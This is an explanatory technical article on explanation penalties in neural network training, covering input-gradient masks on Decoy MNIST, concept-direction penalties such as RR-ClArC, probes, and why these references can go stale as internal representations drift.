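# Why penalties on a model's explanations lose their meaning when its internal representations change

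## What an explanation penalty points at

An explanation penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that increases the loss when the network relies on evidence someone has marked as wrong, even if its answers are right. The wider field is called explanation-guided learning. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in image classification, text classification and answering questions about pictures. In a typical case from medicine, a radiologist who labels a scan as cancer can also outline the lesion, and training can then use both the label and the outline.

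Every explanation penalty points at something, which we call the reference. The reference may be a region of the input, a component of the network, a direction in the network's internal representations, or a small detector trained on those representations. The penalty works only if the reference still picks out the marked evidence after thousands of training steps.

### A digit classifier that reads the corner

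In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built a dataset that shows the problem in a simple form. They added a grey 4×4-pixel patch to a random corner of each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the patch reveals the digit because its brightness is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit. A 0 has a patch of brightness 255, and a 7 has one of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the brightness is random.

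A classifier can do well on the training pictures by using the strokes, the patch, or both. The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a less artificial example. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The paper also points out that a network cannot work out from the training data which solution people intended, since the labels fit both. An explanation penalty is one way to supply the missing information.

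A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list upward. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, written h below. The digit classifier takes in 784 pixel values and outputs ten probabilities. Training computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed by a tiny amount, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This process repeats.

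We can apply the same calculus to the inputs by holding the weights fixed and computing, for each pixel, how much the probability of "7" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. These values make up the input gradient, which is one way to compute an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. If the classifier uses the patch, the input gradient will usually be large in that corner, but not always, for reasons explained below.

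### The loss and its exchange rate

The standard form, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, present it, is

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss

The task loss compares the network's answers with the labels. The explanation loss compares the network's current explanation, for example its input gradient, with what a person marked. Gao and colleagues add an optional third term for general preferences, such as for explanations that involve only a few features.

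The methods differ mostly in their explanation loss, which can penalize wrong evidence or reward right evidence. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that people generally find it easier to identify a wrong reason than a right one, and that rewarding the right reason does not necessarily stop a model from using the wrong one. For example, a classifier rewarded for using the strokes can still use the patch as well.

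The number λ sets how much accuracy on the training labels to give up for a better-looking explanation. When λ is zero, training is ordinary and the network uses the patch. When λ is very large, the task loss hardly counts, and a network can satisfy the penalty by responding to almost nothing. Ross and colleagues report that their classifier then does no better than guessing. They advise raising λ until the penalty and the task loss are roughly equal. They do not recommend tuning it on held-out accuracy when the held-out pictures contain the same misleading patch, because a model that exploits the patch would score well there too.

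The value of λ means little outside its own set-up, since the two losses have different units. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which compares word-level explanations with human ones, tries nine values from 0.001 to 10. Even a good λ doesn't solve every problem. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects that the gradients of the two losses may point in different directions, pulling the weights back and forth until they settle at values that are bad for both.

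### Four kinds of reference

The most direct thing an explanation penalty can point at is a set of input positions. An annotator marks the pixels or words that should not matter, here the sixteen pixels of the patch. These marks form a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as the input. Ross and colleagues' loss, for instance, penalizes large input gradients wherever the mask is one.

A penalty can also point at the attention weights of one layer. Transformers, the architecture used in current language models and many image models, contain attention heads. For each position in the input, a head assigns weights, summing to one, to the positions it takes information from. The developer chooses a layer and turns the annotator's marks into a target for its weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses a target that spreads the weight evenly over the marked words and leaves a tiny constant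 on all others. Its loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. An image transformer divides the picture into tiles, so the target for the digit classifier would give almost no weight to the tile containing the patch.

A concept direction is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents a human concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the concept activation vector (CAV). The method records one layer's activations for inputs that show the concept and for random inputs, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and takes the vector v perpendicular to the boundary. If h is the layer's activation and g maps h to a class score, the directional derivative ∇g(h)·v is the rate at which the score rises as h moves along v. An explanation penalty can push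 this number towards zero. The concept doesn't need a fixed place in the picture. For example, no mask can isolate a colour tint spread over the whole image, but a person can easily collect tinted and untinted examples.

The last kind of reference is a probe, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version to study what individual layers do. A developer fits a probe from labelled examples, much like a concept direction, but keeps the whole classifier, including its threshold. A penalty can then act on the probe's score.

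The last two penalties therefore measure different things. The directional derivative measures whether the answer would change if there were more "patch" in the activation, while the probe's score measures only whether "patch" can be read from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, stress that information can be present in an activation without any later layer using it.

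### Why a reference goes stale

A concept direction is a list of numbers, one for each unit in the layer. The numbers represent "grey patch" only with the weights that produced the activations they were fitted to. The list stays fixed while the weights change at every training step.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 2 for pictures with a patch and 0 for pictures without one, the second tracks the strokes of the digit, and the next layer applies a linear function to both outputs. The concept direction for the patch is then v = (1, 0), and a sensible probe flags any picture for which the first unit's output exceeds 1.

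Suppose training lowers the first unit by 3 on every picture and the next layer's offset makes up the difference. The unit's value is now −1 for pictures with a patch and −3 for those without. The groups are as far apart as before and v still points from one to the other, but the probe flags no pictures. Now suppose instead that the two units swap roles and the next layer's weights swap to match. Then v points at the strokes, so a penalty on v penalizes the classifier for using the digit and no longer for using the patch. Neither change alters any output, so the task loss does nothing to prevent it.

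The general version takes one line of algebra. If the next layer computes Wh, then for any invertible matrix R,

Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh)

so the network can rotate or stretch its activations by R, undo this in the next layer, and behave identically. Nonlinear steps between layers narrow the range of such harmless changes, though swapping units remains possible in any ordinary layer.

Real networks show both kinds of movement. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) traces the failure of a fixed probe to a shift like the one in the example. The two groups are still separable, but on the wrong side of the old threshold. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), undoing a rotation recovers about half of what probes lose as training continues, and recovering the rest requires a correction that also changes lengths or angles. Researchers call such movement representational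 drift and measure it with scores such as CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares two sets of activations.

Barez and colleagues report that directions keep drifting after they acquire a clear meaning, but eventually settle. A direction fitted late in ordinary training should therefore keep its meaning longer than one fitted early. But an explanation penalty may itself add to the drift, because moving the patch's encoding away from v lowers the explanation loss just as surely as ceasing to use the patch.

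Changes in the weights affect some kinds of reference more than others. Pixel positions do not depend on the weights, while attention depends on them in part. The address "tile 1, layer 8" is fixed, but earlier layers mix information across tiles, so the information at that address can change. A head's function can also change during training, as Barez and colleagues note. Concept directions and probes get all their meaning from the current weights. Probes are more fragile than concept directions because a uniform shift in the representations can make a probe's threshold wrong even if the direction stays the same.

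### Three failures that look alike

Suppose someone trains the digit classifier with a penalty, and the explanation loss falls nearly to zero, but the classifier still does badly on the test pictures. Drift or either of two other faults could cause this.

If drift is the cause, the reference is out of date: the old probe detected the patch when it was fitted but no longer does. Fitting a new probe to the current activations, with the same labelled pictures, tests this. If the new probe detects the patch where the old one fails, the model's representation of the patch has changed.

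Even if the mark was right and stayed in place, the score that the penalty lowered may also have been a poor measure of what the model relies on. Barez and colleagues cite findings that gradient-based maps can highlight inputs to which the network is insensitive, that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, and that attribution methods often disagree about the same input. Ross and colleagues concede that input gradients can be close to zero far from the decision boundary. For example, a grey patch may make a classifier so sure of "7" that a slight change in the shade barely moves the probability. The gradient then suggests that the patch hardly matters, although a large change in the shade would show that it does.

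Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which agree with the human's marks, from faithful ones, which identify the features that drive the decision. They invoke Goodhart's law to argue that once agreement becomes the training target, it can improve without the network changing the evidence it uses.

The human annotation can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues observe that annotators miss relevant features and include irrelevant ones, often because they draw coarse outlines. A careless 8×8 mask over the corner might cover the tip of a 7 as well as the patch, and a penalty that works perfectly would then remove evidence the task needs. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked pixels partly because human masks may be imprecise. Concept directions have a similar problem. If most of the example pictures with a patch show zeros, the fitted vector will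 mix "patch" with "round". Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they refit against many different random sets, typically 500 times, and discard concepts with inconsistent results.

The three faults need different repairs. Refitting a probe helps when the model's representation has changed, but the new probe will still reproduce errors in its labels, and it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. The faults can also occur together, in which case fixing only one may change very little.

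The claim that penalties lose their meaning when a network's internal representations change applies only to stale references. If a penalised model keeps its shortcut, that is weak evidence for the claim, because any of the three faults would lead to the same outcome. Failures of pixel masks are hardly evidence at all, because a mask marks the same pixels throughout training. Supporting the claim requires cases where the reference demonstrably picked out the concept at the start and stopped doing so during training, and where a newly fitted reference would have worked.

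## Penalising sensitivity to marked parts of the input

Ross and colleagues built the digit classifier with the grey patch to test their penalty on input gradients. Most later explanation penalties build on this one. Drucker and Le Cun had already penalised input gradients in 1992, but over the whole input and only to improve generalisation. In 2017, Ross and colleagues added a mask, which lets a person specify which sensitivities are wrong.

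### The loss term by term

For one training picture, the loss is

−log p(label) + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ², where S = Σₖ log pₖ

The first term is the cross-entropy, a classifier's usual task loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. In the middle term, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, Aᵢ is the mask's value there, and S is the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities pₖ. This explanation term adds up the squared slopes of S with respect to the marked pixels. The last term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights wⱼ that favours smoother functions. For a whole dataset, the cross-entropy and the explanation term are each summed over the pictures.

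The full mask A is a matrix with one row per picture, so the marked corner can differ between pictures. If nobody annotated a picture, its row is all zeros and it contributes only to the task loss. Ross and colleagues used the logarithms because they worked best in practice. Summing over classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at a decision boundary.

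An annotator who knows that the strokes matter could ask for large gradients there instead. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. Even a good classifier should often have small gradients on relevant pixels, since a clearly written 7 is still a 7 when one pixel of its stroke gets a little darker. And nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant pixel should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant pixel is zero.

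λ₁ was usually 1,000, which made the task term and the explanation term similar in size on these datasets. Accuracy did not change much when the two terms differed by a factor of ten. λ₂ was 0.0001.

### Switching between two valid rules

The clearest demonstration uses pictures of 5×5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. A network can therefore classify perfectly by checking the corners, the top row or both. Without a penalty, it learned the corner rule at every random restart.

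Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network use the top row instead. This took about 1,000 annotated pictures, 5% of the dataset, when they were mixed in at random, but only fifty when every training batch included some. The difference makes sense because a random batch of 256 would contain fewer than one of the fifty on average, so many training steps would have no penalty. The network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of λ₁ and of annotation counts, so a weak penalty may reduce reliance on a shortcut without ending it.

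The choice of mask also affected how much data the network needed. When everything except the corners was marked, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners made accuracy worse on small training sets. This is probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn, as three pixels can all differ in 24 ways but four corners can match in only four.

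### Decoy MNIST

The pictures with the grey patch form a dataset called Decoy MNIST. On ordinary MNIST, Ross and colleagues' network, which has two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, classifies 98% of the training pictures and 96% of the test ones correctly. With patches added, training accuracy rises to 99.6% and test accuracy falls to 55%. Penalising the gradient on the patches brings test accuracy back to about 96%.

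This is good evidence that the basis for the network's predictions changed, because the test doesn't use any explanation method. A network that still relied heavily on the patches would make many mistakes on the test pictures.

Other groups have repeated the experiment with different networks. Friedrich and colleagues also recovered all of the lost accuracy, and needed only a few dozen annotated pictures. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) recovered most of it in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) made the task harder with a decoy that fills half of the picture, swaps sides with the digit at random, and matches a wrong digit in the test pictures.

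| Experiment | Test accuracy without the penalty | With the penalty | Same network, no decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55% | about 96% | 96% |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9% | 92.2% | – |
| Heo and colleagues (decoy fills half the picture) | 15.1% | 72.5% | – |

The penalty helps every time, but it leaves a large gap on the harder version. Accuracy on the digit the network handled worst was only 46.2%.

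### Shortcuts that nobody marked

A mask covers only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. Friedrich and colleagues penalised a skin lesion classifier for using the coloured patches that appear beside some harmless lesions. Test accuracy did not improve, and the explanation maps then highlighted the dark corners of the photographs. No annotator had marked these corners, which may be another shortcut.

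Ross and colleagues offer a procedure called find-another-explanation for cases without annotations. They first train a network normally and compute its input gradients on all the training pictures. They then mark every position where the gradient is at least some fraction of the largest one, often 0.67, and train a new network with a penalty on those positions. They repeat these steps, adding new marks to the earlier ones each round. This produces a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons, and a person who knows the subject picks one.

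On the coloured squares, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third did no better than guessing, as expected, because no rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored the ordinary test accuracy even though nobody had marked the patches. But by the last round, some of the gradients were back on the patches.

The 2017 paper concludes that once accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered the space of possible models. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, says only that it "may have", because the procedure misses some models on some simple datasets. The accumulated marks can also cover every pixel. Each new network then gets the same uniform penalty, and the series stops producing different rules.

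Ruling out a wrong reason also doesn't guarantee that the network finds the right one. *Machine Learning from Explanations* tested this by training networks on only 50 pictures to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then having them judge pentagons cut from the middle of such triangles. Ordinary training gave 71.3% accuracy and the gradient penalty gave 59.6%. The paper recommends removing a known shortcut from the data where possible.

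### What a small slope guarantees

If the explanation term reaches zero, S has zero slope along the marked pixels at the annotated training pictures. The term doesn't constrain the slope anywhere else, and even at those pictures, a zero slope doesn't always mean that the network ignores the patch. Two small examples show what can go wrong.

Take a classifier with two classes. It computes a number z, called the logit, and turns it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for one class and 1 − p for the other. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. The penalised gradient is their sum times the gradient of the logit:

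∇S = (1 − 2p) ∇z

This is zero at p = 0.5, however strongly the logit depends on the patch. A network is therefore not penalised for using the patch on a picture where it gives both classes equal probability. With K classes, the same happens when every class has probability 1/K.

This gap is probably minor in ordinary training, because the task loss pushes predictions on the training pictures away from even odds. Using logarithms also keeps the penalty working on confident predictions, as long as the logit has a slope there. When the classifier is 99% sure, the gradient of the probability itself, p(1 − p)∇z, shrinks to about 0.01∇z, while the penalised gradient is 0.98∇z in size. But a very large λ₁ favours even odds, because a network that always outputs them has an explanation loss of zero, so training can produce a classifier that only guesses.

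The other example is more worrying because the classifier can be confident and correct on every training picture. Let c be the brightness of the patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the network compute

f(c) = ReLU(3c − 1) − ReLU(3c − 2)

where ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. At c = 0 both parts are zero, so f is 0 and its slope is 0. At c = 1 the parts are 2 and 1, so f is 1, and their slopes of 3 cancel. The whole rise from 0 to 1 happens between c = 1/3 and c = 2/3.

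Suppose every training picture of one class has a black patch and every training picture of the other has a white one. If the logit is 10f(c) − 5, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 99.3% on every training picture. The patch alone determines the classifier's answer, yet the task loss is close to zero and the explanation loss is exactly zero.

Decoy MNIST has ten brightness levels, so the same trick would need a staircase function with nine steps, each about ten times as steep. The restored test accuracy suggests that Ross and colleagues' network did not learn such a function, although the penalty does not rule it out.

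Heo and colleagues produced a similar failure by ordinary training. They gave a small network points in a plane and penalised the slope of its output along the vertical axis, which was meant to be irrelevant. Without weight decay, the decision boundary was almost vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the vertical position still affected the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

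They also prove a related result for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions with an adjustable smoothness. If the slope along the irrelevant feature is fixed at exactly zero at all training points and that feature is then moved by δ, their lower bound on the change in the output grows with δ. The bound is small only if the functions are very smooth.

Weight decay smooths the whole network, so it dampens the response to the digit as well as the decoy. On the harder decoy dataset, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but that was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit half. Heo and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.5% to 96.9% by also training on pictures with altered decoys.

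Ghitu and colleagues apply the gradient penalty to a region around each training picture. They consider all changes to the marked pixels up to a size ε and penalise the largest masked gradient. In the example with f(c), any ε above 1/3 would reach the steep part from c = 0, and the penalty would no longer be zero. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so they estimate it by random sampling or a directed search, or calculate an upper bound. The upper bound worked best on Decoy MNIST, where average accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.0% and accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 85.4% to 94.7%.

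Both remedies still need a mask, so neither helps with a shortcut such as a colour tint spread over the whole picture.

### Why drift does not make a pixel mask stale

The marked pixels stay the same, and training recomputes the gradient at every step through all the layers with their current weights, so none of these failures involves an outdated reference.

A change to the network's internal representations that leaves the function from pixels to outputs the same also leaves the input gradient and the penalty exactly the same, even when the patch unit and the stroke unit swap roles. Encoding the patch in different units doesn't avoid the penalty either, because the gradient passes through whichever units carry the information.

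The mask has to match the picture, so if training crops or flips pictures at random, the developer must crop or flip the masks in the same way. This is only a matter of handling the data correctly.

The immunity to drift is complete only when the input is fixed, as pixels are. A language model first turns each word into a vector of learned numbers, and a gradient penalty on words usually acts on those vectors. The network could make all its word vectors ten times longer and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. Its answers would stay the same, but the gradients would shrink by a factor of ten and the squared penalty by a factor of a hundred. The mask would still mark the right words, but the size of the penalty would no longer mean what it did when the developer chose λ₁.

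### If training continues without the penalty

Keeping the reference current helps only while the penalty is applied. Developers often train a finished model further, on new data or for a new task, and may leave the penalty out. No published experiment appears to train a network with an input-gradient penalty, then remove the penalty and continue training on the same data. This experiment would take little compute on Decoy MNIST.

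The loss gives some reason to expect the network to start using the patch again once λ₁ is zero. Ross and colleagues' network reached 99.6% training accuracy with the patches and 98% on ordinary MNIST, so the patch can still lower the loss of a network that uses the strokes, and without the penalty nothing offsets that advantage. How quickly the network would return to the patch is unknown, and the gradient towards it could be weak if the training loss is already very low.

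Friedrich and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, training for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without a penalty and then switching it on. Accuracy fell sharply before recovering, and the patch no longer misled the network. The basis for a network's predictions can therefore still change late in training, and it can probably change for the worse as well as for the better.

Studies of other methods suggest that further training can change a model's reasons for its predictions, though not always. In *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 200 bird species in eleven stages and checked whether its explanation maps peaked on the bird. For species from earlier stages, the share of maps that did so fell by 17.4 percentage points by the end of training. Adding a loss that tied the maps to stored earlier versions reduced the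 drop only to 15.6 points. With a different training method, the drop was just 0.9 points even without that loss, so how much the explanations change depends heavily on how the later training works.

Further training can also strengthen a shortcut without changing overall performance. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) fine-tuned medical image models on two sets of eye images. On the smaller set, where age and disease were correlated, overall performance stayed the same, but the drop in performance after matching patients for age more than doubled. On the larger set, reliance on age barely changed. *GRADIEND* (2025) used a different method to remove social biases from language models. GPT-2 lost the benefit after fine-tuning, and the paper recommends debiasing last if the effect needs to last.

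The amount of the network that later training changes also seems to matter. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The network kept this resistance when researchers retrained only its last layer and some normalisation steps, but lost much of it when they retrained more.

The best evidence against a relapse comes from *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), which found that weight decay and data augmentation have most of their effect early in training, and that removing them later made little difference to performance on new images. But the penalty on Decoy MNIST opposes a particular feature that still helps the model predict the training labels, which weight decay and data augmentation do not do. As long as the training data contain the shortcut, it is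 safer to keep the penalty on until the last step.

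## Penalising sensitivity to an internal direction

A pixel mask cannot isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as a difference in brightness between two hospitals' X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention networks that "detected" cancer from a particular laboratory's staining pattern, which can colour a whole slide. The mask would have to cover the whole image, so the penalty would discourage sensitivity to bone or tissue as much as to brightness or colour.

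*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) instead uses concept directions in a penalty called Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC). RR-ClArC moves the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues from the pixels to a layer inside the network, and corrects a model that has already learned the shortcut.

### The penalty step by step

The developer first splits the network at some layer l. The layers up to l turn a picture into an activation h, and the layers above turn h into a class score g(h). Dreyer and colleagues split their image networks at the last convolutional layer, the last one that scans the picture with small filters. They then record h for pictures with and without the shortcut and fit a direction v that points from the second group to the first. Finally, they train the model for ten more epochs on

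task loss + λ (∇g(h) · v)²

The expression in brackets is the directional derivative from Kim and colleagues' concept test. Squaring it penalises the network whether the shortcut raises or lowers the score.

If everything above layer l is linear, so that g(h) = w·h + b, the gradient is w for every picture and the penalty is (w·v)². When the penalty is zero, the score stays the same however far the activation moves along v. If the layers above l are nonlinear, a zero slope only means that very small movements along v barely change the score, as with pixels.

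With several classes, the slopes can cancel. If a shortcut raises one class score at a rate of 3 and lowers another at the same rate, a penalty on the slope of their sum is zero. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by giving each class score a random sign for each picture before adding the scores. The squared slope is then 0 half of the time and 36 the other half. Its average is 18, the sum of the two squared slopes, so the slopes no longer cancel on average.

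The developer can also penalise the sensitivity of only one class's score. In one experiment, the shortcut was a timestamp printed on pictures of tench, a type of fish. Removing the timestamp direction for all classes reduced accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which need similar features. Penalising only the tench score's sensitivity to that direction left those classes almost unaffected.

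The best λ depends heavily on the network. For the same dataset, it was 10⁸ with one architecture and 5 × 10¹¹ with another. Accuracy on pictures with a misleading shortcut rises with λ up to a point and then falls. Delzer and Bender found that tuning λ becomes unreliable when the validation set has few pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Fitting the direction

Many methods follow Kim and colleagues in taking v from a linear classifier, often a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two groups by the widest possible margin. But the direction that best separates the groups may not be the direction in which the concept moves an activation.

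A layer with two units shows the difference. Suppose the grey patch adds 1 to the first unit, while the picture's contrast adds an amount n, which varies from picture to picture, to both. The activation is (1 + n, n) with a patch and (n, n) without. A classifier with weights (1, −1) subtracts the contrast and separates the two groups perfectly, so it gives v = (1, −1), even though adding a patch moves the activation along (1, 0).

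If the layers above add the two units, their gradient is (1, 1), and its dot product with v = (1, −1) is zero. The penalty is therefore zero, even though every patch raises the score by 1. With v = (1, 0), the penalty is 1, and training can lower it only by making the score less sensitive to the first unit.

Dreyer and colleagues instead use what they call the signal direction, which sums over the example pictures:

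v = Σ (h − h̄)(t − t̄)

Here t is 1 if the picture contains the shortcut and 0 if it does not, and the bars denote averages. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this the pattern direction and show that with yes-or-no labels it points along the difference between the average activations for pictures with and without the shortcut. In the example, this direction is (1, 0) if the average contrast is the same in both groups.

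The example pictures should all come from one class. Delzer and Bender explain that the shortcut is correlated with the label, so a direction fitted across classes would mix the shortcut with the features that define the class. Fitting within a class requires at least one class that has pictures both with and without the shortcut, and no such class exists if the shortcut matches the label perfectly.

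Dreyer and colleagues checked their directions by adding a known artefact to pictures and recording how the activations changed. They computed the cosine similarity between v and the average change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the network VGG-16, the signal directions scored over 0.9 on three datasets, while directions from SVMs and three kinds of regression scored below 0.6.

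The signal direction has an advantage in this test, because the artefact was added to otherwise ordinary pictures and a difference of averages estimates exactly the quantity the test measures. The low scores of the other directions are more informative. On these three datasets, heatmaps of where each direction responds in a picture looked equally good for all the methods, so a visual check would not have revealed the problem.

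The choice of direction also changes the outcome of training. Pahde and colleagues tested the RR-ClArC penalty with different directions on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, after adding timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures. When every test picture carried a timestamp, VGG-16's accuracy was 28% without correction, 36% with an SVM direction and 69% with the pattern direction.

The pattern direction sometimes performs worse than the SVM direction. On hand X-rays with a brightness shortcut, ResNet-18 reached 67% with the pattern direction and 73% with the SVM direction. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may be correlated with the shortcut's direction. They also recommend classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present, because classifiers separate the groups better. A developer may therefore need different vectors for a probe and a sensitivity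 penalty, even for the same concept and layer.

### What the penalty achieved

Dreyer and colleagues tested four shortcuts, two of which cover the whole picture. In Bone Age, a set of X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the pictures in one of five age groups. In ISIC, they hid a text message, barely visible to people, in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some melanoma pictures. The other two were the timestamp on tench pictures from ImageNet and a shortcut already present in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which people with blonde hair rarely wear collars.

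The table gives VGG-16's accuracy in percent. The first three columns of results are for test pictures that all contain the shortcut, and the last two are for clean pictures.

| Dataset and shortcut | Untreated | Input-gradient penalty | RR-ClArC | Clean, untreated | Clean, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, brightness | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| ISIC, hidden message | 34.9 | 42.8 | 57.0 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
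| ImageNet, timestamp | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, collar | 82.8 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.6 |

Bone Age is the clearest case for using directions. The mask had to cover the whole X-ray, and the input-gradient penalty did not help. Dreyer and colleagues tried strengths up to 10⁷, but 0.05 did best on the validation images, and it was apparently too weak to change the model. On CelebA, where a mask can outline the collar, the two penalties perform almost equally well.

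P-ClArC, a simpler method without a penalty, replaces each activation's component along v with the average value for clean pictures. It also did well on Bone Age, reaching 77.4%, so most of the benefit there came from having a good direction. But it was much less reliable elsewhere. On CelebA it cut VGG-16's clean accuracy from 93.7% to 56.6%, presumably because it also removed information that the task needs. The penalty, by contrast, gives the layers above l a chance to adapt.

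Dreyer and colleagues also report that, on VGG-16, RR-ClArC added about 20% to training time, while the input-gradient penalty added about 73% because it has to compute gradients all the way down to the pixels.

These results come from the group that developed the method. Delzer and Bender included RR-ClArC in a comparison on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, but the most consistent of them adds edited images to the training data instead of penalising a direction.

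### When the task and the shortcut overlap

So far, the direction for the shortcut could be separated from the directions the task needs, but training on data with a strong shortcut may make that harder. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, studied this in two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the biased training data, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case.

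At intervals during training, Singh fitted one probe for the sentiment and another for the shortcut, and measured entanglement as the absolute cosine between their weight vectors. As the share of training reviews with the shortcut rose from 0% to 99%, Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%. At 99%, the entanglement in the later layers was about 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 for Gemma. It was at most about 0.15 when the shortcut was a prefix naming one of two speakers, although probes could detect that shortcut almost perfectly.

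Singh concludes that entanglement and damage both rise as a shortcut becomes more common. The evidence is incomplete, because the published entanglement curves all come from training at a shortcut frequency of 99%, so they compare different shortcuts rather than different frequencies of the same one. Llama also lost about 30 points of accuracy with the speaker prefix, even though that shortcut had low entanglement. The entanglement measure uses classifier weights, which can differ from the directions in which the concepts move activations.

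In a second experiment, Singh added a penalty on this entanglement and refitted the probes every ten steps. The penalty improved accuracy without the shortcut when the shortcut was capital letters or overlapping words, but not when it was the speaker prefix. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful runs, which is an odd coincidence, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

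If a shortcut's direction overlaps with the task's, penalising sensitivity to the shortcut also limits sensitivity to the task. Let s be the shortcut's direction and c the task's, both of length 1, with cosine ρ between them. If the penalty forces ∇g·s to zero, a gradient of a given length can keep at most √(1 − ρ²) of its possible response to c. That is 94% at ρ = 0.34, the highest value in Singh's curves for capital letters, and 44% at ρ = 0.9. Moderate overlap is therefore tolerable if the developer knows s exactly, but nearly parallel directions force a choice between keeping the shortcut and losing much of the task.

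Fitting errors cause a different problem. Suppose s and c are at right angles, but the fitted direction is v = s + 0.3c because the example pictures were unbalanced. The penalty is then zero when

∇g·s = −0.3 ∇g·c

If a network uses the task feature correctly, it avoids the penalty by treating the shortcut as evidence against the class. The shortcut still affects the answer, but with the opposite sign.

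Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove such mixing by fitting many directions together. They add a loss that pushes every pair of directions towards a right angle, weighted so that the directions still separate their concepts. In their test, the model used a timestamp as a shortcut for blonde hair, and a white box often appeared alongside the timestamp. With the ordinary timestamp direction, P-ClArC only slightly improved accuracy when every picture had a timestamp, and clearly reduced accuracy on clean pictures. With the adjusted direction, accuracy was good on both.

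They did not test the adjusted directions with a gradient penalty. The method also needs labels for the other concepts. If a network really encodes two concepts in overlapping directions, forcing the fitted vectors apart would move at least one of them away from the change it should represent.

### Why the lower layers must stay frozen

Dreyer and colleagues state that the weights of layer l and all layers below it must stay frozen during RR-ClArC fine-tuning, or v may not remain the right direction. Fine-tuning therefore changes only the layers above l.

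With those weights frozen, v cannot become outdated. The activation h depends only on the picture and the layers up to l, so each picture produces the same h at every training step. The two groups of example pictures therefore keep the same average activations, and refitting v at the end would give the same vector. In the earlier notation for harmless changes of representation, freezing allows only the R that changes nothing.

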